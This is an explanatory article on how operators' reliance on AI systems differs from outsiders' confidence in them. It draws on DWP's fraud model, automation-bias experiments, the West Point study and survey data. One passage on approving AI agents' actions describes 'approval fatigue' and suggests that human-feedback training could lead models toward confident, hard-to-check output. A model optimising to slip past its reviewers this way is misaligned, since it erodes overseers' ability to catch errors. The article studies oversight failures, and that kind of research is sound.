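# Operator reliance and public confidence in AI systems

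## Operators, overseers and what each of them trusts

Operator reliance and public confidence are two forms of trust in AI systems. An operator is a person who uses a system's outputs to do a job, such as a police officer, a radiologist, a benefits caseworker or a programmer. An overseer is anyone outside the operation who holds it to account, such as a regulator, an auditor, a court, a legislator, a journalist or a citizen. Operators work with the system case by case and show their trust by acting on its outputs, which researchers call reliance. Overseers seldom see individual cases, and public confidence, the belief among people outside the operation that a system and its use are acceptable, rests mostly on rules, test results and assurances about how the staff work.

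### A fraud model seen from a desk and from Parliament

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, the money a new claimant can ask for before the first regular benefit payment arrives. DWP provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to an employee who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), explains that this employee sees no risk rating and does not learn that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so being sent a file is weaker evidence of fraud than it would otherwise be. The caseworker therefore has little contact with the model and decides from the file, perhaps with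 a rough memory of how similar files turned out.

Neil Couling, a DWP director general, told a parliamentary committee that "we always put a human being at the point of decision-making", as Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reported, and DWP's assessment describes the human decision as the "ultimate safeguard". In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (traits such as age or race that equality law covers). DWP gave none of these figures in its reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), and said it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That statement may be accurate on a narrow reading, since the advances model refers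 requests for a payment decision.

DWP also published a transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in December 2025, but it withheld seventeen entries under freedom of information law, including how often it uses the model. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's top official, has argued that publishing too much would help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the information leaves legislators with little to rely on beyond the department's promise.

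DWP's promise that staff will make all decisions covers less than people may suppose. Requests that no fraud control marks as high risk normally go through without a caseworker, which DWP calls being "approved automatically". In November 2026 the department was testing another model to select Universal Credit claims for review, and again said that staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

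The claimant is in a third position, that of a decision subject, a person about whom someone makes a decision with the help of an AI system. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, sort a body of research by who does the trusting and point out that subjects, unlike users, cannot stop using the system.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of the vocabulary for discussing operator reliance comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who trusts a system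 may have no time to switch it on. Reliance can also exceed trust. Students in a NASA-funded flight simulation, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, underrated their warning aid's reliability but still missed events that it failed to flag. An auditor can measure reliance from logs, but measuring trust takes a questionnaire, and neither measurement can safely replace the other.

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system, or the organisation using it, deserves trust, whether or not people actually trust it. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, sets three conditions for it. When people use the system correctly, it must dependably do its job well, and it must dependably avoid doing undesirable things. The people who work with it must also dependably use it correctly. A car that drives itself for hours and then needs its bored driver to act at once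 fails the last condition however good its software is, because people are bad at monitoring when they have nothing else to do. Testing the software alone therefore cannot establish that a system is trustworthy.

Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a system and how well it performs. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. They also define resolution, which is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a mediocre one. Their third property, specificity, is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular component or function of the system.

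The same idea applies to particular kinds of case. DWP found that its model referred people in some age groups more often than 35-to-44-year-olds, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. A caseworker who knew the referrals came from the model, and trusted each one as much as the model's overall record justified, would overtrust it for those groups.

Poor calibration leads to what the engineering literature calls misuse and disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit.

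### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and the combined error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence (an error of commission), or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that imperfect decision aids produce both. In benefits work, declining an honest claimant because a model flagged the request would be an error of commission, and passing a fraudulent request because nothing flagged it would be an error of omission. DWP's practice of hiding the score guards against errors of commission but can do little about errors of omission, since outside the control sample nobody looks at most of the requests the model lets through.

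Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is right or more accurate than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term for a narrower finding, that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and avoid the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference, with people following advice more readily when they think an algorithm produced it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) surveys this research, treats both tendencies as dependent on context, and notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field.

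Human review is an arrangement in which a person can check, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. How much it helps depends on both kinds of mistake. For a yes-or-no decision, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the operator catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that the operator rejects. The combined error rate, meaning the share of final decisions that are wrong once system and operator have both acted, is

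*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and the override rate, the share of outputs that operators change or reject, is

*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The operator catches half of the errors, which leaves 50, but also rejects 5 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations, which adds 45. The combined error rate is 9.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without the operator. The operator has overridden 95 recommendations in total, so the override rate is also 9.5 per cent. An overseer who knew only the override rate and the system's 10 per cent error rate would have good reason to think the review was working, even though it barely reduced errors.

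### Legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision or authority is proper and that people ought to accept it. The standard definition in organisation research comes from *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which describes legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by a society's norms, values and beliefs. People may see an arrangement as legitimate because it serves their interests (pragmatic legitimacy), because they morally approve of it (moral legitimacy), or because it is so familiar that they take it for granted (cognitive legitimacy).

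The psychologist Tom Tyler puts more weight on obligation. He argues that people who see an authority as appropriate, proper and just feel they ought to defer to its decisions, and do so without fear of punishment or hope of reward. His concept fits a claimant deciding whether to accept a refusal or appeal, while Suchman's fits a legislator considering whether DWP may keep using its model.

Neither definition requires the authority to perform well. In *Organizational Legitimacy*, Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) distinguish organisations that an audience accepts without recent thought from those it has actively judged proper. They write that an organisation is often accepted because an influential body, such as a state agency, has recently checked it. They also cite the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, who argued in 1977 that conforming to accepted forms "protects the organization from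 having its conduct questioned". If Meyer and Rowan are right, public confidence can reduce the questioning that would show whether it is deserved.

### Different objects of trust

An operator trusts a particular output, while an overseer trusts an arrangement of software, staff and rules. Knowles and colleagues similarly distinguish between trust in the technology, in the organisation behind it, and in structures such as laws and sanctions. They also use "meta-trust", a term from earlier research, for one person's trust that another person's trust in automation is appropriate. A legislator who is reassured to hear that caseworkers check the model is exercising meta-trust. The legislator is confident that the caseworkers trust the model to the right degree, but has no way to observe whether they do.

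Operators and overseers also get different feedback. Operators see individual outcomes, though often fewer than they would like: a pilot may learn within a minute that a warning was false, while a caseworker who declines an honest request may never hear of it again. Overseers get their information late, in aggregate, and largely from the organisation they are supposed to check. When the Independent Monitoring Authority, which looks after the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined the advances model, it discussed DWP's own fairness assessment with DWP and drew on assurances from other organisations (IMA, 2026). The documents it learned of included reports by the National Audit Office and the Information Commissioner's Office. Assurance evidence is the tests, audits, certificates and explanations that someone offers as reasons to trust a system. Lee and See remark that trust "supplants supervision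 when direct observation becomes impractical", which is nearly always the case for overseers.

Operators can usually choose in each case to look again, ask a colleague or ignore the output, within the limits set by managers and workload. Overseers choose less often and have blunter options, such as permitting a use, forbidding it or demanding figures. An operator risks being held personally responsible for a bad decision. An overseer who misjudges the arrangement may let the same fault run through thousands of cases, or keep a useful system out of all of them, and probably faces few personal consequences. Decision subjects bear much of the harm from both kinds of mistake.

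Evidence that persuades one audience can therefore be useless to another. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This would have taught pilots nothing about the controls, and Tate observes that it was irrelevant to regulators, although the public might well take it into account.

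### Four mismatches

Since operators and overseers can each trust too much or too little, calibration can fail in four ways.

| | Trusts too much | Trusts too little |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Follows wrong outputs and misses what the system missed | Rejects right outputs, so the system's accuracy goes to waste |
| **Overseer** | Permits a use whose checks do not work, and stops asking about it | Blocks a use that would serve people better than the alternative |

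When operators' trust in a system doesn't match its reliability, overseers' trust can become mismatched too. Legislators may have confidence in a model because they believe that caseworkers treat it with suspicion. If the caseworkers later come to rely on it, the legislators' confidence becomes overtrust, even though neither the software nor their opinion of it has changed.

The two audiences can agree and both be wrong, and neither is then a check on the other, so bringing them into agreement is not a sufficient remedy. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes how this happened with the Patriot, a US air-defence system that can engage targets automatically under human oversight. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army and its main contractor praised the system despite known problems with the automatic mode and reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Testing before the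 2003 invasion of Iraq included hundreds of simulated aircraft tracks, but the war involved tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features that the tests had lacked. The Patriot hit all nine ballistic missiles that it engaged in 2003, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had the time and the means to stop both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system.

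DWP's statistics can also build in agreement between the model and caseworkers. DWP counts a referral as correct when the caseworker goes on to deny payment. If caseworkers wrongly declined some group of claimants, those referrals would count as correct, and because DWP trains the model on past outcomes, later versions could refer more people like them. Hiding the score stops caseworkers from copying the model, but it does not correct mistakes they make unaided.

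Razin and Alexander conclude that the aim should be to calibrate trust rather than maximise it, and note that vendors have an interest in maximising it. For systems with both operators and overseers, this raises the questions of how the two kinds of trust differ in what produces and changes them, and whether building one group's trust weakens the scrutiny that the other should supply. A promise of human review may lead overseers to ask for less evidence, and a certificate may lead operators to check less.

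## How operators come to rely on a system

Operators who are new to a system usually check its outputs. If most outputs are right, most checks find no errors, and operators begin to check less often or less thoroughly. As they do less of the task themselves, they also get worse at recognising a wrong answer. Eventually the system makes one of its rare errors and nobody catches it.

At first, it is often sensible for operators to check a system less as they come to rely on it. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always exposes an error if there is one. An operator then spends 20 minutes checking for every error found if the system is wrong once in 10 outputs, and more than 33 hours if it is wrong once in 1,000. Unless the error would be very serious, an operator with a queue of cases has better uses for that time, and a manager might well agree.

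### Less checking and weaker skill

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments. Skitka and colleagues' explanation, which the medical article *Black Box Warning* reproduces, is that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

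Experiments on electronic prescribing have measured that effort more directly. Participants spent a smaller share of their time looking at drug references when software gave them alerts, and those who looked less made more errors of omission and commission. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found a similar link in hiring, where the quality of decisions depended on how intensively people checked an AI tool's preselection of applicants. *Black Box Warning* also describes a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

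Skill fades more slowly, so a half-hour experiment cannot show the loss. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare case when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to current AI and cite research on weakened vigilance and pattern recognition among people who use it for long periods. They also worry about beginners. A caseworker who has always had a model to sort the files may never learn what a suspicious file looks like, so a refresher course would have no skill to restore.

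### Reliability and missed errors

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the experiments in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found that participants made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An aid that is sometimes poor gives its users a reason to keep checking and some practice at finding mistakes. Because the comparison is between constant and variable accuracy, it does not show how much vigilance people lose with each gain in accuracy. Lyell and Coiera also call the literature fragmented, and found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

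Even if the effect is real, it need not make the final decisions worse, because a more accurate system also leaves the operator fewer errors to catch. In these hypothetical figures, the operator relaxes a great deal after an upgrade:

| | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Share the operator catches | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| After the upgrade | 10 | 20% | 8 |

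Each error is now much more likely to get past the operator (80 per cent against 30 per cent), but far fewer errors do so in total. An operator who checks less will probably also reject fewer correct outputs. The number of missed errors rises only if the share of errors missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. For example, if the system's error rate fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent while the operator's catch rate fell from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, missed errors would rise from 8 to 9 per 1,000 outputs.

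Overseers risk assuming that the catch rate stays the same after the upgrade. A regulator who learned beforehand that staff catch 70 per cent of errors, and still relies on that figure afterwards, would expect 3 errors per 1,000 to pass when 8 actually do. The errors that remain may also be the kind that people find hardest to spot.

### Effort, workload and time pressure

How much people check also depends on how hard checking is. Researchers studying cockpits and control rooms had tended to blame automation bias on multitasking. Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where the answer was complicated to verify. They concluded that the bias is associated with the mental load of the decision, and suggested reducing that load.

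Evidence is mixed on whether task complexity and interruptions affect automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested both, and neither affected the number of automation-bias errors. Wrong alerts produced commission errors at rates of between 52 and 66 per cent across three comparisons. But prescribing errors fell sharply when the alerts were right, so removing the software would have meant losing that benefit.

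Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, argues that workers have to decide what to check and how without knowing whether there is an error, where it is or what form it takes (Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). People generally know when their own writing is finished, but it is less obvious when to stop checking someone else's work. Workers with a deadline stop when it arrives, which may be too early.

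The largest recent test of how effort affects reliance is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 online workers that the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to mark each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled every error. Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

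Workers who had to type a correction made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through. This fits the idea that people avoid effort, and Beck and colleagues present it as a warning about cognitive shortcuts. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent against 66). That difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics and time spent. The extra effort seems to have discouraged both good and bad corrections. Whether that matters depends on the job, since a missed tumour and a needless second scan are not equally harmful.

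Two other parts of the experiment did not have the expected effects. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the remaining seven. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not help either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have already had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table separately. Three tables is also a very short record compared with months of correct outputs at work, so the result casts doubt on the power of first impressions but not on slow habituation.

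Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a more negative view of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented numbers, but only 31 per cent of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise. Asking people to concentrate would probably do little to help them catch the second kind, because they would need to know more about emissions reporting.

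### The West Point experiment

Online workers have little in common with most operators. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested a group somewhat closer to operators, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The 702 were the participants who had attended university and were no older than 25.

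Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features obscured. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

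| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of trials) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (share of trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Stated trust in AI (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Changed answer when adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

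The first two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Each percentage is a share of all the trials in those rows, whether the advice was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

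The two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, yet one followed wrong advice about twice as often as the other. An auditor who had only the questionnaire would have expected them to behave alike. The average trust scores also hide a difference in opinion. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while members of the public were clearly more likely to agree than disagree.

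Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been through extensive testing, while the public barely responded to this. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system would be reasonable in real life, but in this experiment the researchers set the description independently of whether the advice was right. The cadets would presumably have responded the same way to a false claim about testing, so it is especially important that such claims are true when operators take them seriously.

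The rejection figures of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent need more caution, because they may include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted that answer. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is about what one would get by counting every easier trial with AI advice (236 cadets, five trials each, 44 per cent of them with an AI adviser), and the public's total fits the same calculation. If the count did include trials in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would be counted as rejecting correct advice, and the figures would greatly overstate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

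Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, while accepting that they cannot prove it. There are at least three other explanations:

- **The cadets were better at the task.** The public's 52 per cent in practice is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups survived a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill roughly, so the adjustment may be incomplete.
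- **The samples were three years apart.** Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft has not changed since 2022. People's experience of AI has, however, and by 2025 many more of them had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer.
- **The groups differed in other ways.** The cadets were all at one American academy and received a small amount of course credit, while the public sample came from nine countries.

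Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment also complicates the case for training. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and that bias levelled off among those with the most. If this holds for operators, a short introductory course could increase overreliance before further training reduces it. In the West Point analysis, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, but the researchers tested for a steady rise or fall and could easily have missed a curved relationship.

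Cadets are also students. They made ten decisions each, with no lives at stake and without having seen months of correct outputs. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had the chance to revise an answer without first receiving advice. It is decent evidence that groups with similar stated trust can behave differently, but weaker evidence about how an officer would treat a targeting system after using it for a year.

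### Evidence against a general automation bias

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias in government decisions and did not find it. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from other sources that it might be wrong. They did not defer more to the algorithm than to the human expert in any of the experiments.

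In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different problem, which they call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had discriminatory results, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more alert to bias.

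These findings conflict with the simulator research less than they appear to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer more to a machine than to a human expert who gives the same advice, while Skitka and colleagues asked whether people with an aid miss things that people without one notice. Both sets of findings can be true if people rely on advice in general, and the West Point results suggest that they do. Cadets changed their answers after 6.5 per cent of AI recommendations and 6.1 per cent of human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Dutch experiments are good evidence against the idea that officials defer more to algorithms than to human experts. But one-off scenarios give people no time to become complacent, so the experiments cannot rule out that officials check less once an algorithm has been right for months.

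Whether the operator would have trusted a human adviser just as much makes little difference to the person affected by the decision, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If people overtrust all advice, warning them about AI in particular may not help much.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and running it, with little human direction between them. The user is often asked to approve individual actions, and so has to get a job done and oversee the agent at the same time. A radiologist checks an AI system's finding against a scan, but a programmer judging whether an agent should delete a folder may need to know the overall plan, what the agent has already done and what else depends on the folder.

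The number of requests makes this harder. Suppose that one action in 200 is harmful and the operator catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones. Over 1,000 requests, the operator will on average catch four harmful actions and miss one. To do even that well, the operator has to stay alert through 995 harmless requests, each of which interrupts other work. Mitchell and colleagues describe the likely result as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they are reasonable most of the time.

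*Claude Code auto mode* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. They could still be reading each request, since a perfect reviewer would approve 95 per cent of requests if 95 per cent were fine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

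The main objection to Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures suggest that users are adapting somewhat, moving from approving every step to watching and interrupting. It is unclear whether this is better oversight, because neither approvals nor interruptions show how many harmful actions users missed.

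Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that users' inattention could affect how the systems themselves develop. Developers often train and evaluate models on human feedback, including whether users approved. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may lead models to produce more of it, and later users would find errors harder to see. The mechanism is plausible, but theirs is a position paper and they offer it as a possibility. It would at least give developers a reason to check approvals against an independent measure of whether the action was right.

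### What workers report about checking

Surveys suggest that unchecked AI output is common at work, though most come from companies with something to sell, and they rely on self-reports. A widely reported figure from April 2026 comes from the *AI Oversight Gap Report* by Resume Now, which sells a résumé builder. In its survey of more than 1,000 employed US adults, 35 per cent said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66 per cent of employees said they had used AI output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66 per cent figure would include anyone who had ever done this, even a person who skipped one check in a year.

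Workers give more cautious answers to other questions. In a later Resume Now survey, covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI*, 97 per cent of workers said they turn first to their own judgment or that of colleagues and managers when making a decision, and 72 per cent said they would follow a coworker over an AI if the two disagreed. The outsourcing company Connext Global surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at work. According to HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*, only 17 per cent thought AI could run with minimal human involvement, while 70 per cent thought reliable AI needed either light review or dedicated oversight. These answers are consistent with the figures on skipped checks, because people can believe that AI needs review, prefer a colleague's opinion on anything important, and still send an AI-drafted email without reading it properly.

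Managers appear to trust AI more than the people who report to them do. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey by the workplace research company Charter of 5,002 US office workers who use AI. About a third of executives (32.8 per cent) and managers (34.8 per cent) said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3 per cent of workers without management duties. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, suggests that AI is good at executive summaries and less good at the specific problems that other staff face. Trust also seems to depend on how much the system does by itself. In a survey of 2,700 decision-makers commissioned by the software company SAS, 66 per cent trusted AI agents and about three-quarters trusted generative AI more broadly (Semafor, *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds*,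 2026). Nearly 90 per cent said that agents already played some part in their organisation's decisions.

Charter did not measure whether executives act on the AI's advice, and the West Point results are a reason not to assume that they do. But executives and managers decide how many cases an operator must finish in a day. If they overestimate the system, they may leave operators too little time for checking, even when the operators have doubts.

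## How outsiders come to have confidence in a system

People outside an operation see few of a system's outputs, if any, so their confidence has to come from something else. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that it comes from the rules around AI and the people who enforce them.

### Trust in the rules

Knowles and Richards begin with a common model of trust, in which a person first forms a belief about someone's ability, good intentions and integrity, then decides to accept a risk, and then acts. The model comes from research on colleagues who work together. It suits an operator fairly well, but Knowles and Richards argue that it fails for an ordinary citizen at every stage:

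- **Belief.** Judging an AI system takes expertise and continued attention. Citizens lack both for most of the systems in their lives, and often don't know that a system was involved.
- **Decision.** Whether AI is good for society is a different kind of question from whether to risk relying on a colleague for a task.
- **Action.** Citizens seldom have a choice to make. As Knowles and Richards put it, "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI."

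The lack of choice also means that public distrust does little to discipline companies. A claimant who distrusts a benefits model still needs the benefit, so the company behind the model doesn't lose sales as a distrusted shop would.

Patients rarely check a surgeon's qualifications, because they assume that somebody licenses surgeons and removes the bad ones. Knowles and Richards, drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, say this kind of trust requires signs that people can recognize (such as a white coat in a hospital), visible penalties for breaking norms, and officials with enough power to impose those penalties. The public learns whether these exist mainly by watching how regulators, legislators and company staff behave. Knowles and Richards call the object of this trust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the whole arrangement of rules and enforcement, not the companies that make or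 use AI.

Knowles and Richards conclude that the public needs a qualified auditor who can examine a system's documentation and has the authority to act on it, and that people do not need to trust individual systems. In 2021 they found little of this in place. There were plenty of ethical principles but few norms for applying them, and companies wrote documentation voluntarily, mostly for internal use. Their argument implies that a claimant would have to believe that someone competent had examined DWP's advances model and could stop it, but would not have to understand how the model scores requests.

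If Knowles and Richards are right, improving a system will not by itself raise public confidence, since nobody outside sees the improvement. One system's failure will also reduce confidence in others. An operator can distrust one function of a program and keep using the rest, but a citizen who hears of a discriminatory model learns that the rules did not prevent its use, and so has reason to doubt other systems under the same rules. An agency that announces it has found and withdrawn a harmful system may gain public confidence, because it has shown that somebody is checking. Knowles and Richards say that hiding such cases erodes trust. They say the same of public explanations of how a model works, because these imply that people have to judge the model for themselves.

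### Weaknesses in the argument

The public cannot assess auditors any better than it can assess models. It has to rely on signs that an auditor is competent and independent, and an organisation can produce those signs without the competence or independence behind them. Knowles and Richards say that certification helps if it represents a genuine audit, but a citizen cannot tell from the certificate whether it does. They also hold that seeking to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. That would be true if the public could distinguish earned trust from good presentation, but much of their own argument is that it can't. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining where confidence comes from than for showing that it will be deserved.

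The paper's causal claim is also untested. It attributes public distrust to the lack of a regulatory system, but it also describes decades of stories about machines escaping control, marketing that presents AI as magic, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Any of these could produce distrust even under excellent rules. The paper does not compare countries or industries with stronger and weaker enforcement, which might separate the explanations.

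People can also have views about particular systems when they know something about them. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, showed more than 450 people eight pairs of fictional systems, such as a driverless lorry and a driverless overnight bus, and asked which system in each pair they would trust more and why. Respondents gave nearly 3,000 written answers, which covered accuracy, privacy, the risk of bias and similar concerns. One respondent disliked a system's data collection but expected it to make the output more accurate. These answers weaken the claim that the public can only relate to AI as an abstraction. They don't refute it, because Inie described each system to respondents and asked them to imagine using it, whereas decision subjects often have no description of the system and don't use it themselves.

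The claim that people do not choose AI is also less true than it was. About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). These users may well carry their experience over to AI systems they never see. A chatbot that invents a reference could lower someone's confidence in a benefits model, though it is poor evidence about that model. Knowles and Richards's argument still holds for the benefits model, which no claimant chose.

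### What a promise of oversight is worth

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, measured how much various facts about a system affect its perceived legitimacy. They recruited 294 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated 30 short descriptions of government decisions made by a computer program, for a total of 8,820 ratings. Another 305 people rated 9,180 descriptions of decisions made by humans. Participants showed how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate" by moving a slider that ran from −100 to +100, with the numbers hidden.

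The descriptions varied at random in four respects:

- The decision was about which potholes to fix, how to fund schools, where to send police patrols, what health services a patient gets under the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid, or whom to release on parole.
- The data came either from people's online browsing or from information gathered for that decision.
- Between 10 and 50 per cent of the decisions were wrong.
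- The organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision, notified citizens that a program makes it, or did neither. (This applied only to the computer program.)

| Who decides, and under what arrangement | Mean legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional overseeing it | 8.94 |
| Program, with notice to citizens only | −3.86 |
| Program, with neither | −26.39 |
| Humans | −8.72 |

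Only the program overseen by a professional got a positive average legitimacy rating. Once Waldman and Martin accounted for the other features of the descriptions, having a professional added 11.08 points compared with notice alone, and each increase of ten percentage points in the error rate subtracted 10.80. A program that is wrong 30 per cent of the time and has a professional overseeing it would therefore seem about as legitimate as one that is wrong 20 per cent of the time and only notifies people. Compared with having neither safeguard, having a professional added about 34 points, as much as lowering the error rate by roughly 32 percentage points.

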